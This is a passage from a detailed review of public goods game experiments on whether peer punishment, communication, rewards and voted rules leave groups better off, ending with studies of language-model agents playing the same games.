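Most of the experiments so far changed one or two features of the game and kept the rest fixed. Their results differ on whether punishment leaves groups better off, but so do their group sizes, lengths, payoffs and players, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Alsobay and colleagues instead varied 14 features at once, across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants who made 147,618 decisions.

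Their study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Science* in April 2026. The published abstract, given in Rand (2026), *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, has the same totals and range of effects as the preprint but no longer lists rewards among the most important features. The averages and forecasting results come from the preprint.

### Fourteen features, varied together

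The players met online and received 20 tokens each per round.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Length | 1 to 30 rounds |
| Number of rounds | Known or unknown to players |
| Contribution type | Any amount, or all or nothing |
| Framing | Opt-in or opt-out |
| MPCR | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Communication | Chat window or none |
| Other players' earnings | Visible or hidden |
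| Identity of those who punish or reward | Visible or hidden |
| Punishment | Possible or not |
| Rewards | Possible or not |
| Price of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 tokens |
| Punishment ratio | 1:1 to 1:4 |
| Tokens a reward gives for each token spent | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Under opt-in framing, players started with their tokens and chose how many to contribute. Under opt-out framing, the tokens started in the common pool and players chose how many to withdraw. The money at stake was the same either way. Players always saw what everyone had contributed.

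Each design was a combination of the other 13 features, and separate groups played it with and without punishment. In the first wave, Alsobay and colleagues spread the designs evenly over the possible combinations and, with few exceptions, ran each design once with punishment and once without. This gave 335 usable groups, and 150 designs had a usable group in both conditions. For the second wave, they drew 20 new designs at random and preregistered them, putting them on record before collecting the data. They kept 8 to 12 groups in each condition, 417 in all.

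### The average effect

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution without punishment, share of endowment | 73% | 74% |
| Contribution with punishment | 80% | 82% |
| Normalised efficiency without punishment | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Normalised efficiency with punishment | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Estimated change in efficiency | −0.089 | −0.043 |
| p-value of that change | 0.005 | 0.056 |

Punishment raised contributions in both waves and lowered average efficiency, although the drop in the second wave was just short of statistical significance.

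The accounting rule gives a rough idea of how much punishment cost. A group that neither punishes nor rewards has a normalised efficiency equal to the share of its endowment that it contributes. In the first wave, the extra contributions should therefore have raised efficiency by about 0.07. It fell by about 0.09, so punishment must have used up about 0.16, more than twice what it brought in. In the second wave, it used up about 0.12 and brought in about 0.08. (These figures are approximate because about half of the designs also allowed rewards, which can add to or reduce a group's earnings.)

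### How widely the effect varied

Punishment's published effects on efficiency range from a 44% loss to a 43% gain. The loss was larger in absolute terms because it started from a higher level. Efficiency fell by 0.34, from 0.78 to 0.44, in the case with the loss and rose by 0.24, from 0.56 to 0.80, in the case with the gain.

Both figures come from the first wave, which had only one group per condition, too few to measure the effect in any one design. Alsobay and colleagues therefore sorted similar designs into 20 clusters and compared the groups with and without punishment in each cluster. The largest gain comes from a cluster of 17 groups and has a standard error of 0.07, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The largest loss comes from a cluster of 13 groups and has a standard error of 0.22, so it is compatible with no effect. Efficiency fell in 15 clusters and rose in five, but the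 change was more than twice its standard error in only two, one rise and one fall. Dividing the designs into more or fewer clusters would also have given different extremes.

The second wave is better evidence because it had several groups in every condition. Its worst design fell from 0.72 to 0.40, again a 44% loss, and its best rose from 0.63 to 0.81, a 29% gain. Even these extremes are probably exaggerated, because the highest and lowest of 20 estimates usually owe something to luck. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that about 37% of the variation between designs in the second wave reflects real differences in the effect of punishment and the rest reflects chance. Still, chance is unlikely to explain all of the variation (p = 0.048 in the second wave and 0.019 in both waves together).

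### Predicting the effect in a new setting

If the effect of punishment depends on the setting in a regular way, results from some designs should help predict results in others. Alsobay and colleagues fitted five statistical models to the 150 complete pairs from the first wave, then tested them on the 20 new designs. Each model predicted efficiency with punishment from the design's features and the efficiency of the group without punishment. For this test, they measured efficiency as a share of the earnings under full cooperation. They chose this simpler measure because it was familiar to the people they asked to make the same predictions.

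Those people were 53 academics, six of whom had published on public goods games, and 500 online workers. Alsobay and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group. They scored every set of predictions by its out-of-sample R². This measure compares the predictions' squared errors with those from always guessing the first wave's average. A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than that guess, and 1 means they are perfect.

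| Prediction | R² | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Best statistical model | 0.53 | 4.5 |
| Average of the online workers' forecasts | 0.05 | 6.4 |
| Average of the academics' forecasts | 0.02 | 6.5 |
| First wave's average every time | 0 | 6.6 |
| Punishment changes nothing | −0.16 | 7.1 |

(The last R² is calculated from the published errors.)

The best model was an elastic net that allowed every pair of features to interact. An elastic net is a form of regression that shrinks the weight of anything that adds little to the prediction. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model, though the most accurate online worker did almost as well. With only 20 designs, the model's lead over the academics' average is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error runs from −0.10 to 3.71 percentage points, which just includes zero.

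The comparison favored the model, which had learned from 150 results of the same experiment. The academics had seen none of them, were unpaid and typically spent about half a minute on each prediction. Their poor score suggests that knowing the research on punishment is not enough to work out how a dozen features combine. Academics who had studied the same 150 results might have done much better.

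The model's typical error of 4.5 points also applies only to the average of about ten groups. When Alsobay and colleagues tested the model on single first-wave groups held back for testing, its typical error was about 13 points. It is therefore much less useful for deciding whether one particular team should be able to punish.

The players in both waves came from much the same population, mostly experienced online workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, so Alsobay and colleagues expect their model to predict less accurately for other populations. For example, punishment left groups of students slightly better off in Boston and far worse off in Muscat. A model of this kind would predict nearly the same result for both cities, because the students played the same game and earned about the same without punishment.

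Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that these games are far removed from settings such as vaccination or recycling, and advises policymakers to run a similar experiment in the setting that concerns them.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later used the data to test simulated players in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. They had language models play the game after reading short descriptions based on how real participants had behaved. In new designs, the spread of normalised efficiency across simulated groups was closer to the human results when the descriptions covered a single well-chosen trait than when the models had no description. Adding more traits did not clearly improve the match. A simulation could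 still produce a realistic spread of efficiency while getting the effect of punishment wrong.

### Which features mattered

Alsobay and colleagues measured how much each feature mattered by shuffling its values among the 20 new designs and recording how much the best model's error grew.

| Feature | Increase in error when shuffled | Relation to efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 60% | Higher with chat |
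| Framing | 18% | Depends on contribution type |
| Contribution type | Ranked third | Depends on framing |
| Length | 11.5% | Higher in longer games, but only with chat |
| Visible earnings | Ranked fifth | Depends on other features |
| Rewards | 4.6% | Higher with rewards |
| MPCR | Very small | Higher with a higher MPCR |
| Punishment ratio | About zero | No clear relation |

Communication ranked first by a wide margin. Without correct information about it, the model's typical error would rise from 4.5 points to 7.2, which is worse than always guessing the average. Communication also ranked first in the other four models, though the order of the remaining features differed between them.

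Alsobay and colleagues suggest that chat lets group members coordinate and agree on what to contribute and when to punish. In a group of ten with an MPCR of 0.4 and a punishment ratio of 1:3, a free-rider who keeps 20 tokens gains 12. Four punishment points cancel that gain and destroy 16 tokens, including the 4 that the punishers spend. If each of the other nine members buys one point without knowing what the rest will do, they destroy 36. The experiment did not test whether this kind of coordination explains the effect.

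Part of communication's lead may have little to do with punishment. People who can talk tend to cooperate more even without punishment, and the model is meant to adjust for this using the earnings of the group without punishment. But in the first wave, each setting usually had only one such group, and one group's earnings are an unreliable guide to how well groups in that setting usually do. The model's estimate for communication may therefore include some of the success that groups who could talk would have had without punishment.

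Groups that could reward as well as punish did better, and players rewarded one another almost twice as often as they punished. But some designs paid out up to 1.5 tokens for each token spent on a reward, so rewarding could make a group richer without making punishment more effective. In one game, 15 players agreed in the chat to spend all their tokens on rewarding one another. They reached an efficiency of 27, on a scale where full cooperation is 1, and Alsobay and colleagues excluded them as an outlier.

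A higher MPCR was consistently associated with better results, but the effect was too small to improve the predictions much. The effect may be partly arithmetic, because when contributions are worth more, each token lost to punishment is a smaller share of what the group could earn. Group size, whether players knew the number of rounds, and whether they could see who had punished whom had no consistent effect and did little to improve the predictions.

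### Features that depend on one another

Framing was the second most important feature, but its effect depended on how players could contribute. Opt-out framing made punishment work better when players could contribute any amount, but worse when they had to contribute all or nothing. The benefit was smaller and the harm greater when players could also see one another's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues did not expect this reversal and do not explain it. Taking a whole endowment out of the common pool may look more like theft than failing to contribute does, and so provoke harsher punishment, but this is only a guess.

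Punishment had better results in longer games only when players could chat, and the improvement was smaller when earnings were visible. Groups that can talk may establish a norm early and then rarely need to enforce it. Visible earnings could undermine this because punishers can see that those who never punish earn more, or because retaliation becomes easier. Retaliation seems the less likely reason, because whether players could see who had punished them made little difference to the predictions.

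An experimenter who varied only framing would therefore have found either that opt-out helps or that it harms, depending on the type of contribution the game used. The same is true of length and chat. This could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

### Why the punishment ratio mattered so little

In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, which covered the same range of ratios, punishment left groups slightly worse off at 1:1 and clearly better off at 1:4. In the online experiment, the ratio was the least important feature for prediction.

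Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the context may matter more than the punishment technology, or that the model may have fit quirks of the first wave that did not carry over to the second.

A third explanation, which their data do not test, is that contributions online were already so high that a harsher threat could not raise them much. Without punishment, Nikiforakis and Normann's groups contributed 23% of their endowment, while the online groups contributed 73%. Where most people already contribute, a harsher ratio deters few additional free-riders but still makes every punishment more destructive. The online result is therefore only weak evidence that the ratio would not matter in a group that cooperates little.

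### Long games without communication

In the fifty-round Nottingham experiment, groups earned more with punishment even though players could not talk, but in the online study, longer games helped only when players could talk.

The limit of thirty rounds can't fully explain the difference. Engelmann and Nikiforakis chose thirty rounds for their Melbourne experiment because the Nottingham data suggested that this was long enough for the gains from punishment to exceed its costs. Their players could not talk either, and the gains still exceeded the costs in the second half of the game. But many of the online games were much shorter. Online players made about 14 contribution decisions each, and the Melbourne groups broke even only at about round 15. This helps explain why the average online group lost by punishing, but not why longer silent games did no better than shorter ones.

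The experiments also differed in other ways. The figures below are calculated from the published data, except for the online contributions and efficiency.

| | Melbourne | Online, first wave |
|---|---|---|
| Players per group | 4 | 11 on average |
| Contribution without punishment | 26% | 73% |
| Efficiency without punishment | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Efficiency with punishment | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Value of each round's endowment | A$1.20 | US$0.07 |

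The starting level is probably the most important difference. Even in rounds 16 to 30, the Melbourne groups with punishment reached an efficiency of only 0.64, less than the average online group achieved without punishment. Punishment in Melbourne addressed a problem that many of the online groups did not have. However, the online average includes groups that could chat, and those that could not probably contributed less, so the gap between comparable groups is likely to be smaller than the gap in the table.

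Group size is a weaker explanation. In a large group that cannot talk, several members may unintentionally duplicate each other's punishment of a free-rider, as in the example of the group of ten. But if this were a major cause of the losses, group size should have been a better predictor.

Online players may also behave differently from students in a laboratory. They had much less money at stake. A punishment point cost 6 cents in the Melbourne experiment, while a token spent on punishment cost an online player a third of a cent, and the Australian and US dollars were worth about the same at the time of the Melbourne experiment. Small stakes might make people more willing both to contribute and to punish on a whim. This is speculation, because neither experiment compared online and laboratory players in the same game.

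Finally, the online study contains very few games like those in Nottingham and Melbourne. Only one design in sixteen, or about 11 of the 170 in the first wave, would combine no chat, opt-in framing, contributions of any size and no rewards. If the designs were evenly spread, about one of those 11 would also have had five players or fewer and lasted at least twenty rounds. The model's predictions for small groups playing long games without chat therefore depend almost entirely on how other kinds of groups behaved, so the two laboratory experiments are better evidence for such groups. A direct test would have online players play the Nottingham game for fifty rounds, with and without chat.

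## Do other ways of enforcing cooperation leave groups better off?

Communication was the strongest predictor of efficiency in the online experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, so groups might do as well by talking as by punishing. Comparing punishment only with no enforcement can't test this. Nikiforakis and Normann's groups at 1:3 earned 26.15 tokens per round, 3.34 more than the control's 22.81. But if the same people could have earned 30 tokens by some other means, using punishment instead left them 3.85 tokens short, which is more than the 3.34 they gained over the control.

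Researchers have tried several other means, including conversation, rewards, and rules or fines that the group adopts by vote.

### Talking, with and without sanctions

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared talk, sanctions and the two together. Groups shared a common pool that worked like a fishery, in which each person's use leaves less for the others. In each round, players divided their tokens between an outside market with a fixed return and the pool, whose return per token fell as the group put more into it. The group did best if everyone limited their use of the pool, but each player gained by using it more.

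The figures below are returns from the pool as a share of the maximum, for players with 25 tokens per round. They come from Ostrom's later review, *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999). In the sanctioning experiments, players paid fees of 5 to 20 cents to impose fines of 10 to 80 cents.

| What players could do | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor sanction | −3% | −3% |
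| Sanction only | 39% | Gain wiped out |
| Talk face to face before every round | 62% | 62% |
| Talk once, then sanction | 85% | 69% |

Sanctions alone produced no net gain for the groups. Groups that talked once and then sanctioned did slightly better, by 7 points, than groups that only talked, but they also talked less often, so the difference does not isolate the effect of sanctions. Players who only talked used scolding as a cheap substitute for fines. When they saw from the group's total use of the pool that somebody had broken an agreement, they scolded the unknown culprit, who usually went back to the agreed amount.

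*Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Bochet, Page and Putterman, 2002) made a cleaner comparison by testing each kind of talk with and without punishment. Students at Brown University played the public goods game in groups of four for ten rounds. Each player received 10 experimental dollars per round, and the MPCR was 0.4, so everyone earned 10 a round if nobody contributed and 16 if everybody contributed fully. The punishment ratio was 1:4. Some groups met face to face for five minutes before the first round. Others used an anonymous chat room before rounds 1, 4 and 7, or exchanged only proposed numbers before every round. Each condition had 8 to 12 groups. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

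| Communication | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Net earnings without punishment | Net earnings with punishment | Loss to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 6.93 | 12.85 | 12.52 | 1.6 |
| Numbers only | 4.68 | 6.72 | 12.89 | 12.48 | 1.6 |
| Chat room | 8.14 | 9.59 | 14.88 | 14.93 | 0.8 |
| Face to face | 9.62 | 9.77 | 15.77 | 15.74 | 0.1 |

Groups with chat alone earned 2.03 more than groups with neither chat nor punishment, and groups with both earned 2.08 more, so adding punishment to chat raised earnings by only 0.05. Punishment raised contributions in the chat groups (p = 0.039), but its cost used up almost all the benefit. Groups that met face to face had hardly anything left to gain from punishment, since they reached 0.96 on the normalised scale without it.

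Talk might make punishment more effective in other settings than in this experiment. Bochet and colleagues did not allow threats in the chat room or in face-to-face meetings, so players could not agree in advance on what would happen to a free-rider. In the numbers-only condition, players could do something similar by displaying the punishment they were considering, but it did not help.

The effect of talking may also fade. Without punishment, contributions in the chat groups fell from 7.83 in round nine to 5.21 in round ten, and even the face-to-face groups dropped to 7.81. Ten rounds are too few to show whether a single conversation would keep a group cooperating for fifty. Talking also takes time, which net earnings don't include, and is harder to arrange in a large group.

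Taking from a pool instead of giving to one probably doesn't explain why sanctions did poorly in the common-pool experiment. In *Peer Punishment in Repeated Isomorphic Give and Take Social Dilemmas* (Ramalingam, Morales and Walker, 2018), 47 groups of four played two versions of a public goods game with identical payoffs. In one, players contributed up to 20 tokens. In the other, the tokens began in the common pool and players could withdraw up to 20. After ten rounds without punishment, about half of the groups played twenty more in which each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Punishment raised efficiency only in the withdrawal version, partly because players punished low contributors more often there. Alsobay and colleagues found the same advantage for opt-out framing, where tokens also start in the pool, when players could contribute any amount.

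### Rewards

A reward also costs the person who gives it, but the recipient gains. Suppose each token spent on a reward gives the recipient *g* tokens, and the average member spends *w* tokens on rewards. The accounting rule for the change in net earnings per head then becomes

$$(nm - 1)\,\Delta c - (1 + k)\,p + (g - 1)\,w.$$

If *g* is 1, a reward only moves money from one member to another, so the group loses nothing even if the reward has no effect on contributions. If *g* is above 1, rewarding makes the group richer even if no one contributes more.

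Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, compared sanctions with rewards that transferred tokens between group members without changing the group's total. Groups of four at Indiana University played ten ordinary rounds with 6 tokens each and a marginal per capita return of 0.5. In each of ten further rounds, they received another 6 tokens after contributing, which they could keep or spend on the others. A token spent on a sanction took one token from the target, and a token spent on a reward gave the recipient one. Nine groups played in each of four conditions: sanctions, rewards, both, and a control.

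In the first round with sanctions, players spent 31% of their extra tokens on them, or about 1.9 tokens each. Each sanction destroyed two tokens, while each additional token contributed raised the group's earnings by only one, so each member would have had to contribute 3.7 more tokens, out of an endowment of 6, for the group to break even. Earnings rose by about 10 percentage points by the last round as players sanctioned less, but for most of the game these groups earned less than any of the others.

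Players spent 41% of their extra tokens on rewards at first but only 3% by the end. Contributions collapsed too, ending below those in the control. Yet rewards seemed to work while players gave them. In a regression, a token of reward was associated with one extra token contributed in the next round, compared with about a tenth of a token for a sanction. At those rates, a one-token reward adds a token to the group's earnings in the next round at no cost to the group, while a sanction adds a tenth of a token and destroys two.

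Rewards probably faded because they are expensive to sustain. When everybody cooperates, a threat of punishment costs nothing, but members must still pay the rewards they have led others to expect, and each saves money by stopping. Groups that could use both rewards and sanctions had the highest contributions and earnings. They spent 42% of their extra tokens on rewards in the first round and only 8% on sanctions, so they avoided most of the early losses.

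In a 2009 experiment in *Science*, players in fixed groups of four kept the same identities throughout and could pay 4 units to give another player 12 or to take 12 away. Rewards sustained contributions as well as punishment did and left groups with higher earnings. When players had both options, rewarding led to higher contributions and payoffs, while punishing lowered payoffs without affecting contributions.

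Part of that advantage came from the game's design, in which each reward created a net gain of 8 units. A player who exchanged rewards with all three other members gained 24 units per round, twice the 12 per person that full contributions from everyone added. Real favours can also create value, since an hour of expert help can be worth far more to the person who receives it than to the one who gives it. But people can exchange such favours without a common pool, so a fair test of rewards as enforcement would subtract the gains from the exchanges themselves. Sefton and colleagues' design does this automatically, and rewards alone did not last in that experiment.

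### Rules and fines that the group chooses

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter decided who could punish whom. Ostrom and colleagues also invited experienced players back to decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how much each member should use the pool. Four of six groups adopted such an agreement. They reached 93% of the maximum, or about 90% after fines, and broke the agreement only 4% of the time. The two groups that did not agree reached 56%. Groups that can agree on rules may be better at cooperating anyway, so the rules may explain only part of the 37-point difference.

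Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009) had groups vote on whether members could punish people who contributed less than the average, about the average or more than the average. No group ever voted to allow punishment of high contributors. Most eventually allowed punishment of low contributors only, and these groups had high contributions and high earnings.

A rule like this prevents the antisocial punishment that did so much damage in Muscat and Athens. However, the voters were students at Brown, and a majority in Muscat might have voted differently. The software also blocked forbidden punishments. A group without such software would have to stop members from breaking the rule, which would also take resources.

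Formal sanctions remove the decision to punish from individual members. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) let groups vote between no sanctions, peer punishment and a formal scheme that automatically fined people for what they did not contribute. The scheme had a fixed cost that members paid even if nobody free-rode. Groups were less willing to adopt it when it cost more, and they chose peer punishment surprisingly often and used it well. Peer punishment and fines too small to make contributing in a member's own interest both worked better when a group had voted for them than when the experimenters imposed them.

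Nikiforakis and Normann's game gives a rough limit on what a formal scheme could cost and still beat peer punishment. A player there loses 0.6 tokens by contributing one, so any fine above 0.6 per token withheld makes full contribution the selfish choice. If everyone responds, each member earns 32 tokens per round minus the scheme's fixed cost. Members of the groups at 1:3 averaged 26.15 per round over ten rounds, so a formal scheme would do better if it cost each member less than 5.85 per round. In rounds 6 to 10 those groups averaged about 29.1, which lowers the limit to about 2.9. Peer punishment costs less as people learn to cooperate, but a police force or an auditor still has to be paid, so peer punishment does better over many rounds unless the formal scheme is cheap.

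### Voting with their feet

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants, in populations of twelve, choose in each of thirty rounds between a community with sanctions and one without. Members of the community with sanctions could reward one another, or punish one another by spending one token to remove three from the target. Only about a third chose this community at first. By the end more than 90% had joined it, and they contributed almost everything, while contributions in the other community fell to nearly nothing.

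This shows that people who dislike the idea of sanctions can change their minds after seeing how both communities perform. By the later rounds, members of the sanctioning community also clearly earned more than members of the other one.

The experiment is weaker evidence about net efficiency. Cooperators left the community without sanctions and free-riders stayed, which would have lowered its earnings even if sanctions had no effect on anyone's behaviour. The later earnings also leave out what members paid to establish cooperation. To measure the total effect, an experimenter would compare earnings over all thirty rounds with those of whole populations that never had the option to sanction. Participants could also choose only between sanctions and no enforcement, so their preference for sanctions doesn't show whether they would have preferred a community where members could talk.

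### Choosing incentives to maximise welfare

In many models, theorists judge an institution by how much cooperation it produces or how little it spends. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) instead look for the policy that maximises everyone's total payoff minus the institution's spending.

In the simpler version of their model, each member of a population of *N* either cooperates, paying *c* to give someone else *b*, or defects. People tend to copy those who earn more. An institution spends θ on each cooperator to reward them, which raises the cooperator's payoff by *a*θ, or spends θ on each defector to punish them, which lowers the defector's payoff by *k*θ. When *i* members cooperate, welfare is

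$$\text{reward: } i(b-c) + i(a-1)\theta \qquad \text{punishment: } i(b-c) - (N-i)(1+k)\theta.$$

The second expression contains the same $(1+k)$ as the accounting rule for peer punishment.

An institution that only wanted to maximise cooperation would always raise the strength of its incentive, θ, because a stronger incentive always makes cooperation more common. To meet a cooperation target at the lowest cost, it would choose the smallest θ that met the target. The policy that maximises welfare can differ from both. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the best θ for welfare is either zero or close to the level at which cooperating and defecting give equal payoffs. If rewards are worth more than they cost, spending more than a cooperation target requires can also increase welfare.

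The best level of punishment was often zero, even though punishing would have produced more cooperation. To find a case where the best level was clearly above zero, Nguyen and colleagues had to make the benefit of cooperating 25 times what the cooperator gave up.

Rewards did better under most conditions. The theorem compares a reward and a punishment that change the incentive to cooperate by the same amount. With 100 people, its formula implies that a reward beats even the harshest punishment if the recipient gets at least 54% of what the institution spends. This is mostly because taking 1 unit from a defector destroys at least that unit. If half of the money for a reward is lost, giving a cooperator 1 unit costs 2 and wastes 1, which is no more than the punishment wastes.

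However, the model's measure of welfare favours this result because it adds up payoffs only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors. A fully cooperative population must still give any rewards it has promised, but it gets the benefits of cooperation without having to punish anyone. The long fixed-group experiments found that punishment left groups better off for this reason, and the model leaves this stage out.

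The same choice affects which level of spending is best. When cooperating and defecting give equal payoffs, the population stays mixed for longer, so the model counts welfare over more rounds. With 100 people who nearly always copy the higher earner, raising a reward slightly above the level that equalizes payoffs makes cooperation much more likely to take over. It also lowers measured welfare by about 40%, mainly because the count ends sooner. The best policy could be different if welfare were averaged per round, including the rounds after cooperation has taken over. The institution in this model also never punishes a cooperator by mistake, which makes punishment look better than it would in practice.

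### Enforcement outside the laboratory

Guala (2012) accepts that people are willing to pay to punish, but doubts that this willingness sustains cooperation in real communities. In the societies Guala reviewed, people more often relied on gossip, ridicule, avoidance and collective decisions, which put little burden on any one person.

Neither Gächter's reply nor the evidence from the Turkana settles the question, partly because it is unclear what should count as a loss. A villager who scolds a neighbour spends no money but risks a quarrel, and the neighbour may lose only some pride. In the common-pool experiment, such scolding usually worked and destroyed no earnings. The 1:3 ratio used in laboratory punishment may therefore greatly exaggerate what a group loses through scolding, though a feud could cause larger losses than any experiment. Ostrom adds that people in the field rarely use penalties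 designed by someone else and more often work out their own.

Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) tested whether strangers punish at all. In the main underground station in Athens, actors littered or blocked the escalator by standing on the wrong side, and observers recorded passengers' reactions. A minority of passengers confronted them. Passengers objected less often to littering than to blocking the escalator, although more people knew the rule against littering. With so many passengers, anyone who objected could hardly expect to benefit from the offender's better behaviour later. The reactions are therefore fairly good evidence that some people will enforce a norm even when doing so leaves them worse off.

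In a later experiment in Germany by Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014), actors dropped litter in front of bystanders, who sometimes then had a chance to help the actor with a small problem. Some bystanders confronted the actor and others withheld help, but confrontation was less common when withholding help was possible. Ohtsuki and colleagues' model suggests that withholding help usually leaves the population better off than punishing the offender.

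These experiments measured how often people punish, but not what either side lost in the confrontations or whether the stations became cleaner. They therefore cannot show whether the benefits of punishment among strangers outweigh these losses.

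## Does punishment by AI agents raise what their groups earn?

Researchers have started to run the same games with AI agents, mostly language models, in place of people. Each agent receives the rules and the results of earlier rounds as a written prompt, and replies with the number of tokens it will contribute or punishment points it will buy. Some researchers want to know whether models can stand in for human subjects, while others are interested in how groups of AI agents will behave when they work together.

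None of the five studies discussed here both measures net earnings and compares them with a matched control. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) and *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, in groups with and without punishment. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did the same with a model they had trained to work in teams. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied much simpler agents that learn each game from scratch by trial and error.

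| Study | Agents | Control without punishment | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo | Qwen 2.5 in six sizes, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | Yes | Contributions |
| Bin Tareaf | Open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters | Yes | Contributions and spending on punishment |
| Zarov and colleagues | Avalon-M1-Mini (120 billion parameters) at several stages of training | Yes | Contributions |
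| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, o1-mini, o1-preview, o3-mini | No | Contributions and net earnings |
| Tang and colleagues | Small neural networks | No | Earnings before the cost of punishment |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and models with more of them are usually more capable.)

The accounting rule can still settle some cases, because the loss to punishment can't be less than zero. If a group contributes less when it can punish, it is worse off no matter how little it spends on punishing. If it contributes more, whether it is better off depends on how much it spends.

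### Models that contribute less when they can punish

Teo used the four-player, ten-round game that Herrmann and colleagues ran with students in 16 cities. The players were models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, and each group consisted of four copies of the same model. The last column shows how many more units of punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed.

| Parameters (billions) | Last-round contribution without punishment | Last-round contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
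|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

In the human data that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but the models' contributions fell at every size. Lower contributions alone cost each member between 0.15 and 1.39 tokens in the last round, and whatever the agents spent on punishment added to that loss. Punishment therefore left these groups poorer in the last round, though the figures don't show whether it did so over the whole game.

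Teo gives no significance tests for these falls, and some are small compared with the effect of changing one word in the prompt. In further runs with four of the model sizes, the same sanction was called a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or "punishment". At 14 billion parameters, last-round contributions ranged from 5.92 to 10.70 tokens depending on the word, a gap twice the largest fall in the table. No word consistently did better than the others. Contributions were lower than without punishment in 15 of the 16 combinations of model size and wording, so the evidence that punishment lowered contributions is stronger than the evidence for how much it lowered them.

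Bin Tareaf used the same payoffs with models from several developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. For nine models, groups with punishment could be compared with groups without it. In four of the nine, last-round contributions were lower with punishment, in one case by 53% of the endowment. A drop that large reduces each member's earnings by 6.4 tokens in that round, before anyone pays for punishment.

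The agents also spent heavily on punishment. The median model bought punishment in 97% of its games, and median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. Bin Tareaf labels these as points spent, so they don't include the targets' losses. Each point spent took three from the target, so targets lost another 7.5. The total loss was 10 tokens per person per round, in a game where full cooperation adds at most 12. Nikiforakis and Normann's human groups lost about 3.4 at the same 1:3 ratio.

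### Little room for improvement

Most of these models already contributed a lot without punishment. The published averages put the median model's contribution at 53% of the endowment in the first round and 79% in the last. Even if punishment had raised contributions to 100%, it could have added only 5.6 tokens per person in the first round and 2.5 in the last. A group with median contributions and median spending would therefore lose at least 4.4 tokens per person in the first round and 7.5 in the last. This is only a rough calculation, because the medians may come from different models and spending probably varied from round to round. (If the 2.5 points were instead what targets lost, the total loss would be 3.3 tokens, still more than the possible gain in the last round.)

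Few of these models showed the decline in contributions that punishment prevents in human groups. Of the eleven with enough runs, seven contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less. Teo found that contributions without punishment rose slightly over the rounds at every size, while the St. Gallen students' contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

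Two of Bin Tareaf's models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never bought any punishment, and their contributions stayed the same, so being able to punish neither raised nor lowered their groups' earnings. Qwen3-8B was already contributing everything. Qwen3-14B contributed half its endowment in the first and last rounds, when full contribution would have earned each person 6 more tokens.

All these results may depend heavily on how the experimenter writes the prompt. Bin Tareaf tested this by changing how the games were presented but not their rules. Describing an agent in a table instead of a sentence raised one model's contributions to the public good by 21% of the endowment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered another model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. These effects are as large as many that researchers attribute to punishment.

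### Whom the models punished

At three of the six model sizes, Teo's agents punished high contributors more than low ones. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an agent that contributed 10 tokens more than another received about 6 more units of punishment. If these units are punishment points, each of which takes 3 tokens from the target, an agent lost 1.9 tokens to extra punishment for every token it contributed, on top of the 0.6 it would normally lose, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

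The largest model did the opposite and punished low contributors more. By the formula in the section on antisocial punishment, contributing earns an agent more than free-riding in this game if each extra token reduces the punishment it receives by more than 0.2 points. In the largest model's groups, the reduction was 0.25 points, so contributing was slightly more profitable, but contributions still didn't rise. This would fit Teo's broader conclusion that the models choose a level of contribution suited to the general kind of game and barely revise it over the rounds.

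Retaliation doesn't explain why some models punished high contributors. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the models punished high contributors most strongly in the first round, before anyone had a reason to retaliate. At 7 billion, however, low contributors received more punishment than high contributors in the first round.

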